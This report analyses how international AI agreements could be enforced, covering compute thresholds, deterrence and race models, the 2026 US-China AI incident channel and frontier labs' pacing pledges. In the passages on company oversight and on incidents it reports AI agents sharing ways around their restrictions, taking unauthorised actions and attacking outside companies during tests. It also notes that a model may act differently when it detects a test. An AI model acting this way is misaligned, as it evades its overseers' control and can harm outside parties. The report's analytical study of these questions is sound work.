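# Enforcing international AI agreements when companies compete and capable models get cheaper to build

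## What enforcement requires, and three pressures against it

In an international AI agreement, states accept common limits on how they and the companies on their territory build or use advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. As of late 2026, the most ambitious texts are drafts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wrote one of them, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. In a paper of the same title, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) concede that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

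An agreement needs enforcement as well as political will, because a state can sign it and then break it, or fail to notice that a company in its territory has broken it. Three pressures make violations more likely or harder to detect. First, companies gain by reaching a capability before their rivals. Second, they often do not know, or do not report, what happens inside their own systems. Third, a given capability takes less computing power to build each year, so more actors can build it and they are harder to spot.

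### The rule, the check and the response

A binding agreement has a rule, a way of checking whether parties comply (verification), and a response to breaches. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing breaches, and the prospect of it deters parties from trying. The MIRI draft contains all three elements. Its first article forbids signatories to develop or deploy superintelligence. The draft makes this ban concrete by limiting the size of training runs, and inspectors would check those limits by tracking AI chips and their use. In response to breaches, the draft provides for sanctions and asset restrictions and, where other methods fail, recognises a right to narrow cyber and military operations against the facilities concerned.

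Verification and enforcement can fail separately. A state may catch a rival cheating but have no penalty it is willing to impose, or it may threaten a severe penalty but have no way to detect cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, and leaves enforcement outside its scope. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives verification three uses: detecting breaches, deterring them, and letting an honest party prove that it is complying. The third use is especially important for AI, though arms control debates tend to focus on the first two.

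### From the treaty to the machine

Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the frontier work. The MIRI draft therefore forbids each signatory to permit others within its jurisdiction to work towards superintelligence. The state must then bind companies by law, and each company must control its staff and its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own with access to software and often to the internet. The state also needs information from companies to know whether they are complying. Unless a government has its own inspectors, it can only certify compliance by repeating what its companies have told it.

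Companies may not have the information that enforcement depends on. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, developers themselves find many properties of frontier models hard to verify, and techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to prove anything to an outsider. A company may also not know what its agents are doing. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes agents from one US company that used an abandoned website to exchange ways around their restrictions. A government could have reported that activity to a treaty partner only if the company had noticed it and told the government.

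At the state level, enforcement is difficult because AI develops quickly and political systems differ. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, observe that frontier laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank opposed to AI arms control, argues that China would cheat and that a treaty would constrain American firms at home more than Chinese ones. The prediction that China would cheat is hard to test in advance, but uneven constraint is a fair objection to any agreement that relies on national authorities alone, since the same text can produce strict supervision in one country and a formality in another.

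### Why compute became the thing to count

A checkable rule needs something outsiders can measure. Most proposals use compute, meaning the computing power used to train or run AI and the chips that supply it.

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, its parameters. In a training run, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers until the model does well on its training data. The first and usually largest stage, pretraining, uses general data such as text from the web; post-training then adds skills and shapes behaviour. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total measures the size of the run. A common rule of thumb is that training a standard model takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

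Someone who never sees the model can estimate the same total from the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual standard for comparing facilities, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that rate, 10,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days, and 100,000 reach it in about 29. Inspectors can therefore treat a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a rule applies, as a number of chips running for a number of days.

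The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a fuller case for focusing on compute. Frontier development needs a great deal of it, and it can be measured. It sits in large physical sites, unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Governments can deny it to a party, so it can be used for enforcement as well as checking. Very few firms supply it, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow and partly because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites.

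Compute is still a proxy for what the parties care about. Scher and Thiergart would prefer rules based on whether a system is safe, but they fall back on pretraining compute because the science of AI safety is too immature to support such rules. As algorithms become more efficient, developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold covers fewer of the systems it was meant to cover.

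### When cheating pays

Whether a party complies depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Let G be its gain from cheating, p the chance that others detect the breach, and L the loss that follows detection. A party that weighs these up complies if

G < p × L.

In a hypothetical case where G = 10, L = 40 and p = 0.3, the expected loss is 12, which exceeds the gain, so complying is the better choice. If competition between companies raises the value of being first so that G = 15, the expected loss is still 12 and cheating becomes the better choice. The same happens if G stays at 10 but weaker oversight lowers p to 0.2, because the expected loss falls to 8. After either change alone, the penalty would have to exceed 50 to restore deterrence. If both changes happen together, it would have to exceed 75, nearly double the original 40.

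The value of p often depends on each step in the chain from agent to state. Suppose that a company notices a breach in its own systems with probability 0.8 and reports what it notices with probability 0.75, and that its government tells its treaty partners with probability 0.5 (these figures are also invented). Then p is 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the company's monitoring slips so that it notices only slightly more than half of breaches, p drops to 0.2 without anyone deciding to cheat. Outside inspection helps because it does not depend on these steps.

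Deterrence also works only on those who know they are breaching an agreement, since a company unaware of a breach cannot weigh the penalty for it. Penalizing companies only for breaches they knew about makes this worse, because it gives them a reason not to look.

Under the condition as written, the cheater keeps its gain even after detection. If other states act early enough to take the gain away as well, the test becomes (1 − p) × G < p × L, and the example with G = 15 passes again, since 10.5 is less than 12. Early detection therefore deters cheating more than the same chance of late detection. Sceptics worry about the opposite case, in which the prize for cheating is a system so powerful that its owner can ignore sanctions. L then shrinks to whatever other states can impose before that system exists.

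Cheaper training makes the condition harder to meet because smaller runs are easier to hide, which lowers p, and because more actors can afford them. The increase in actors can greatly raise the risk on its own. If each capable actor has a 2% chance of committing an undetected breach, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^n for n actors, which is about 10% with 5 actors and 87% with 100. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, an entry in a student essay contest, counts only about two dozen frontier laboratories in the United States and China together, which would give 38%. To hold the risk at 10% with 100 actors, inspectors would have to cut each one's chance from 2% to about 0.1%.

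The formula assumes that the actors' breaches are independent, which in practice they would not be. If a single blind spot in the monitoring lets either every actor through or none, the chance of at least one breach is lower than the formula gives, but several may happen at once. If one actor's breach leads others to follow, the 2% goes up. The figures illustrate how quickly small risks add up and are not forecasts.

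### Two readings of the race between states

So far G has been a fixed number, but between rival states it depends on what the other side is doing, and analysts disagree about how.

On one reading, each side is always better off cheating. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) applies this reading to military AI, arguing that both countries would be safer with restraint, yet each accelerates for fear of falling victim to the other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

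On the other reading, restraint is the better choice for each side as long as it knows the other will also restrain itself. Babic and Wong (2026) model the United States and China this way, as players in a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, and any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag together is stable because no one gains by leaving, but everyone hunting rabbits is also stable because no one can catch the stag alone.

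*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, fits both readings into one model. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that skimps on safety, without seeing the other's choice. One will be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The winner receives a payoff of A, and the other country receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

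When the other side holds back, accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, the game is one of coordination, with the structure of the stag hunt. Take invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, so that the extra prize is 1.6. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| What the countries do | Shared cost c = 1 | Shared cost c = 2 |
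|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates, the other holds back | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| It holds back, the other accelerates | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 4 |

With c = 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. With c = 2, a country does best to hold back if the other holds back. If the other accelerates, it still does best to accelerate too, because the catastrophic risk already exists and holding back would not reduce it.

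That last point exposes a gap in a popular argument. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that it is rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it, while only the winner gets the prize. The RAND model also has a shared risk and a prize that goes mostly to the winner, yet the risk determines which game the countries are in. Ignoring the risk makes sense for a country that is sure its rival will race regardless. But if the rival is holding back, a country that accelerates creates the danger itself and bears it along with everyone else.

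*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a loss of control must be for restraint to be the better choice when the other side does not build. Let W be the value of winning with a safe system, D the size of the loss if the winner loses control, and q the chance of that happening. Building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and leaving things as they are is worth zero, so restraint is better once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader replied that some leaders might value victory as highly as they fear catastrophe, for instance if they hoped that superintelligence would spare them from ageing and death. The objection has force because the threshold depends on the ratio of W to D, which nobody can measure.

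The essay also quotes two opponents at length. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that an arms control equilibrium around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because a lag of months could become permanent and each side would fear that the other would race ahead. Hunter Ash, writing in 2026, rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and so can retaliate, but if superintelligence is decisive, building it is the same act as using it, and a state that discovers a breach too late cannot retaliate. The essay's formula answers Ash's claim that an agreement needs a chance of catastrophe well above 50%, but not the point about timing, which concerns whether states can detect a breach while they can still respond.

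Repetition might be expected to help, since a party that cheats today can be made to pay tomorrow. Abraham and colleagues find that it helps only under conditions. In an ordinary game with no known end, the threat of future punishment can sustain cooperation. The arrival of AGI ends this one. Write s for the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C for each country's interim return when both hold back, and F for the interim return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

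((1 − s)/s) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the figures from the c = 1 column, the bracket equals 0.6, so C must exceed F by about 0.07 if s = 0.9 and by 0.6, nine times as much, if s = 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as the decisive moment approaches. Commercial competition makes it harder still, because F includes the revenue from being ahead. The findings in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, are more pessimistic. Mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in its one-shot game, and adding repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the result worse. The model produces conditions for cooperation only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

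### Testing the case for mutual restraint

Martin and Kelly (2026) give the firmest recent statement of the hopeful view in the legal journal Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in November, argues that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and audit. The models above show what must be true for the thesis to hold.

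The shared risk has to outweigh the advantage of being first, and both governments have to believe that it does. Some evidence suggests the advantage is smaller than racers suppose. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and that estimates of the gap between US and Chinese frontier models have shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. If rivals catch up that fast, the advantage of being first is small. But this argument assumes that a lead does not help the leader extend it. Aschenbrenner assumes the opposite, that AI systems which improve AI could turn a lead of months into a permanent one.

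A close race makes a deal more attractive to sign and, quite possibly, more tempting to break. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in Lawfare that the closer a race for powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes, because it preserves the existing balance. But in the RAND model, the temptation to cheat depends on how far a sprint shifts the odds, and a sprint probably shifts them most when the competitors are about even. A clear gap creates a different problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any arrangement that leaves it permanently second.

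Even with the right payoffs, each side needs enough confidence that the other will hold back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, treats this confidence as the condition for rational restraint. Under the RAND payoffs, a country does better by holding back when its confidence that its rival is also holding back exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, where c is the shared cost. In the example with c = 2, this threshold is 80%, and doubling c halves it to 40%. The same calculation qualifies the LessWrong result. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk of catastrophe makes restraint rational only for a country that is completely certain its rival is holding back. At a 20% risk, 44% confidence is enough.

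There is little sign of such confidence. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the US and Chinese governments as each regarding the other as the problem. Verification would have to make up for the missing trust, and what it must do depends on whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors must catch cheats and a penalty must follow. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on a partner it believes is honest, so the inspectors' main task is to maintain that belief. False alarms then become as dangerous as missed breaches, because a mistaken suspicion is enough to send a willing party back to racing.

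The remaining premise is that a state decides for its companies. Abraham and colleagues assume this, and the phrase "rational for each state" presupposes it. But a company's interests can differ from its state's, because the company keeps much of the gain and bears only a small share of the harm to everyone else. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations (whose argument is separate from Martin and Kelly's) expects that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely even though the heads of rival firms are asking for one. If so, two governments could both prefer restraint, know this about each other, and still see the agreement fail inside their own borders.

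*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, presents the defensible version of the thesis, that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under specific conditions, and treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question. Martin and Kelly's conclusion is sound for two governments that fear the technology more than they want to lead in it, can see enough of each other's conduct, and can control their own firms. Governments may already have some of that fear, but they still have to build the ability to monitor each other and control their firms.

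## The US–China channel for AI incidents, September 2026

In 2026 the United States and China opened a government dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. These measures are a first step towards each country seeing more of what the other is doing. Neither commits them to build less AI or to build it more slowly.

Officials from the two countries had held one earlier round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not outlast the Biden administration. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, this was mainly because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran them, without institutions that had both technical skill and authority over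 frontier models.

President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced a new dialogue, although at first only the Chinese government announced it as a formal result. Plans for the channel became more concrete in September, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal at that stage as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

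### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published the results late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council followed a day later. A news report, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes the AI passages from both, which differ in a few words:

| | White House | State Council |
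|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | "established" | the sides agree on its establishment |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Subject of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The names differ because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites a White House statement that both leaders had agreed to use the term, yet the Chinese government kept "AI" in its own account. If both terms cover all AI, the channel has the same scope in both accounts. But "superintelligence" usually has a narrower meaning, as in the MIRI draft, so a government could use the ambiguity to avoid reporting an incident with an ordinary model.

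Both texts also omit the national security qualifier that Lim and Kok reported, and neither replaces it with another. On the day of the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Judgements of the result varied. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), found no major breakthrough and called the one-page Chinese statement light on detail. The Chinese state broadcaster, in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), called the channel an important breakthrough and a regular, institutionalised mechanism. The second description goes further than either government's text supports. The programme also quoted Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society as saying he understood the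 channel was already running. His remark is second-hand, and neither government appears to have confirmed it.

### What Shenzhen added

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the plan in New York on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

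Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel or the round of dialogue due that month, and no public report of that round seems to have appeared by early December.

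One outlet, BigGo Finance, reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders also agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. The Chinese account doesn't mention this, and on the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global regulation of AI. Without a text from either government, the guardrails are best treated as unconfirmed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected the leaders to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. That summit had not taken place as of 5 December.

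### What the arrangement contains and lacks

The two governments have agreed to discuss risks and benefits, hold at least one more round of talks, and set up a way to send alerts. The published terms set no limits on training, deployment or any capability, and they provide for no inspections or penalties. They also impose no duty to report. In EconoTimes' account of Bessent's plan, either side *should be able to* send a prompt warning, which leaves each government free not to send one.

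A government that stayed silent about a serious incident would not break any published term. In the deterrence condition, the penalty L is therefore zero, apart from any damage the silence does to US–China relations.

### What counts as an incident, and who would know

Events will be reported through the channel only if someone recognises them as incidents. An AI agent breaking into a foreign government's computers is easy to classify, but other cases are harder. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled tests, an episode that the Tsinghua University scholar Dong Ting discusses in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). The tests caused no known harm, but they revealed behaviour that could cause harm elsewhere. If such results count as incidents, the channel will carry frequent technical notices, but if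 only actual damage counts, warnings will come after the damage has occurred.

Military errors raise the same difficulty. CCTV News recounts a CNN report that a chatbot used by a US intelligence analyst wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. US forces had begun preparing to board the ship before an officer reviewed the intelligence report and found the mistake. A navy would have strong reasons to keep such a near miss secret, but it is the sort of event a rival would most want to hear about if one of its own ships were involved.

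A company is usually the first to know about an incident because its staff run the models and hold the logs, though in the military case the government knows first. The company has to warn its own government before the warning can reach the other country, and the channel improves only the communication between the two governments.

Officials also have to judge what the company tells them, and Asia Society finds that neither government is well equipped to do so. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in testing frontier models, but it has no power over their release and works with companies by voluntary agreement. The Treasury leads the dialogue and has influence with the president, but it has only a small staff and little experience in AI. China also lacks an evaluator with clear authority over frontier risks. An alert could therefore reach an official who has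 the power to act on it but cannot tell whether it is true.

Delay matters most when an incident resembles an attack. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), US and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with nuclear command networks or launched a military cyber operation, the affected government might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A company that investigates for a day before calling its government would be too late to inform that decision. A false alert can also do harm, because the recipient may shut down healthy systems, suspect a trick, or pay less attention next time.

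A simple calculation shows why governments would tend to report too little. Let q be the chance that an apparent incident is real, F the cost of sending an alert that proves false, and M the cost of keeping quiet about a real one. Sending is the better choice when q × M exceeds (1 − q) × F, which means when

q > F/(F + M).

If a mistaken alert does 1 unit of harm (F = 1) and a missed incident does 9 (M = 9), both invented values, officials should send an alert once they are more than 10% sure. But much of M falls on the other country, and a government that counts only 1 of those 9 units as its own loss will wait until it is 50% sure. Even an accurate alert reveals a weakness in one of the sender's leading companies, which raises the threshold further. A duty to report would lower it. So would an understanding that neither side will treat a mistaken alert as a hostile act, which matters because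 many honest alerts will be mistaken at a threshold of 10%.

### From a promise to a claim that others can check

Even if an alert arrives in time, the channel gives the recipient no way to check the sender's explanation that an AI agent attacked without orders. The recipient needs one, because a government that had launched the attack deliberately would say the same.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a joint proposal on this point. It has twelve US, Chinese and other authors, and the Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. The paper draws on past cooperation between the two countries and examines how to turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that an outsider can check.

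Both presidents could endorse the goal of keeping AI under human control, but no inspector could confirm that it had been met. An inspector could check a more specific claim. A hypothetical example is that a named company ran an agreed set of tests on a given model before releasing it, and that the model scored below an agreed danger level. Evidence can show this claim to be false because it identifies a model, a time, a test and a result. But the claim is much narrower than the goal, since a model can pass every agreed test and still behave badly in a situation that nobody tested.

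Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Work by other authors illustrates what each could involve:

- **Oversight** relies on people with access. Auditors could examine the company's test records, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board adds legal protection for employees who can confirm or contradict what their employer says. The board does not accept companies' own reports as a substitute for outside checks.
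- **Proof** relies on mathematics. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods by which one party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other that the code was right, the data were right and the result is valid. The second party never sees the data. Applied to the example, a company could prove the test score without handing over the model.
- **Infrastructure** relies on the machines. An essay in the security journal War on the Rocks suggests that an agreement could require data centres to produce logs of their use, and that later chips could attest to how their owners had used them without revealing the details of a training run.

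The approaches complement each other. A mathematical proof can show that a test ran on some model, but inspectors or hardware records must still show that the company released that same model. Dong describes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. A government could also use such records in the incident channel to support its statement that an agent had acted alone, but they would not prove it, because a person could have given the order outside the system that kept the records.

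Shih and colleagues describe their mechanisms as varying in maturity, and expect practical arrangements to need more research, testing and work with governments and industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reports that confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it, already works at limited scale on recent Nvidia chips for computations that are not very sensitive. It says a scalable system secure enough for the most sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort. Dong adds that a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a difficulty that arms inspectors never faced.

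### Where the governments stand on slowing down

Better verification would make it easier to agree on a limit to AI development, but in September neither government wanted a limit. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowing of frontier development, Trump initially responded by calling existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese leaders and state-backed media by dismissing Amodei's warnings as fearmongering to help the United States, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

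The tone has softened since then, more in Beijing than in Washington. During the September visit, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and guard together against misuse of AI. Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Bessent's plan for the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). At home, the administration's June order on frontier models also relies on voluntary cooperation. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

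China supports safety rules but opposes a pause. An article in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *既要防失控又不愿落后 中美AI安全治理各走各路？* (2026), compares this position to fitting good brakes so that a car can go faster and more steadily. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) judged that Beijing was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US firms. Dong's essay helps to explain why. Dong argues that US institutions write the safety standards around US companies' products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" now serve industrial policy and export controls as well as safety. China has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July.

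### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of starting small expect the channel to build habits that a later agreement will need. Officials learn whom to call, and they have to settle what words such as "incident" and "serious" mean before they can write rules that use them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees particular value in sharing methods for testing models for dangerous abilities, since research on frontier safety is newer in China. The channel may also help restraint directly if the two countries are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, because it gives them a way to clear up false alarms.

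The opposing worry is that an easy agreement satisfies the demand for action and leaves enforcement unresolved. Wagman argues that a workable pact needs enforceable brakes as well as shared warning signs, and the channel can at most pass on the warnings. The Geneva talks of 2024 show how quickly a dialogue can lapse when no institution depends on it.

The events of 1963 support both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline that June, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. They signed a binding treaty against nuclear tests less than two months later, so the hotline did not take the treaty's place. But the treaty exempted underground tests, the category that required intrusive verification, as the War on the Rocks essay stresses, and both countries kept testing underground for decades.

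There is little sign that the AI channel displaced a stronger agreement in September 2026. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, had urged the presidents to use their meeting to start gaining time for work on controlling AI, but Trump was resisting new guardrails and Beijing had no interest in a pause on American terms. Without the channel, the two governments would probably have reached no agreement on AI. The risk that the channel will take the place of stronger measures will grow if a major incident creates pressure for limits, because both governments could then respond by pointing to the channel, which obliges them to do nothing.

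## The 2026 pledges to slow down, and competition between companies

While the US and Chinese governments avoided any limit on AI development, people inside the leading companies began asking for one. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Over the next six months the discussion moved from pausing to pacing, or deliberately slowing the rise of frontier capabilities without stopping development.

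### From a staff letter to a chief executive's plan

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

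The signatories wanted the means to slow down later but did not call for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes them urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary "technical and governance tools". OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

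The letter also explained why the companies had not slowed down by themselves, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more urgent case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons to do so now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside companies during a test. Amodei feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

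He had seen little point in earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors, ongoing access like an employee's.
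2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in US companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

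### What Anthropic promised in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The law would set a minimum that US states could exceed, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

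The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. Companies already use models to write code and filter data. At the extreme, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should allow. To separate these cases, he proposes requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

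Anthropic has committed not to use a model that advances the frontier in research on more capable ones for 14 days after it finishes training the model. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) presents the commitment as a new waiting period, and Amodei calls it an experiment.

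The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to safety work, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

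Outsiders would find these promises hard to check. A company that postpones a pretraining run can use the same chips for something else, so the data centre's power consumption may not reveal the delay. Checking the 14-day wait would require records of when training ended and which model each research team used afterwards. Someone would also have to decide which models "advance the frontier". A smaller, cheaper model that fell just short of that threshold could assist research immediately. Anthropic can end the experiment at any time, and nobody outside the company can penalise it for doing so.

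### How fast the research is moving

The value of a two-week wait depends on how much AI contributes to the research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, studied this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

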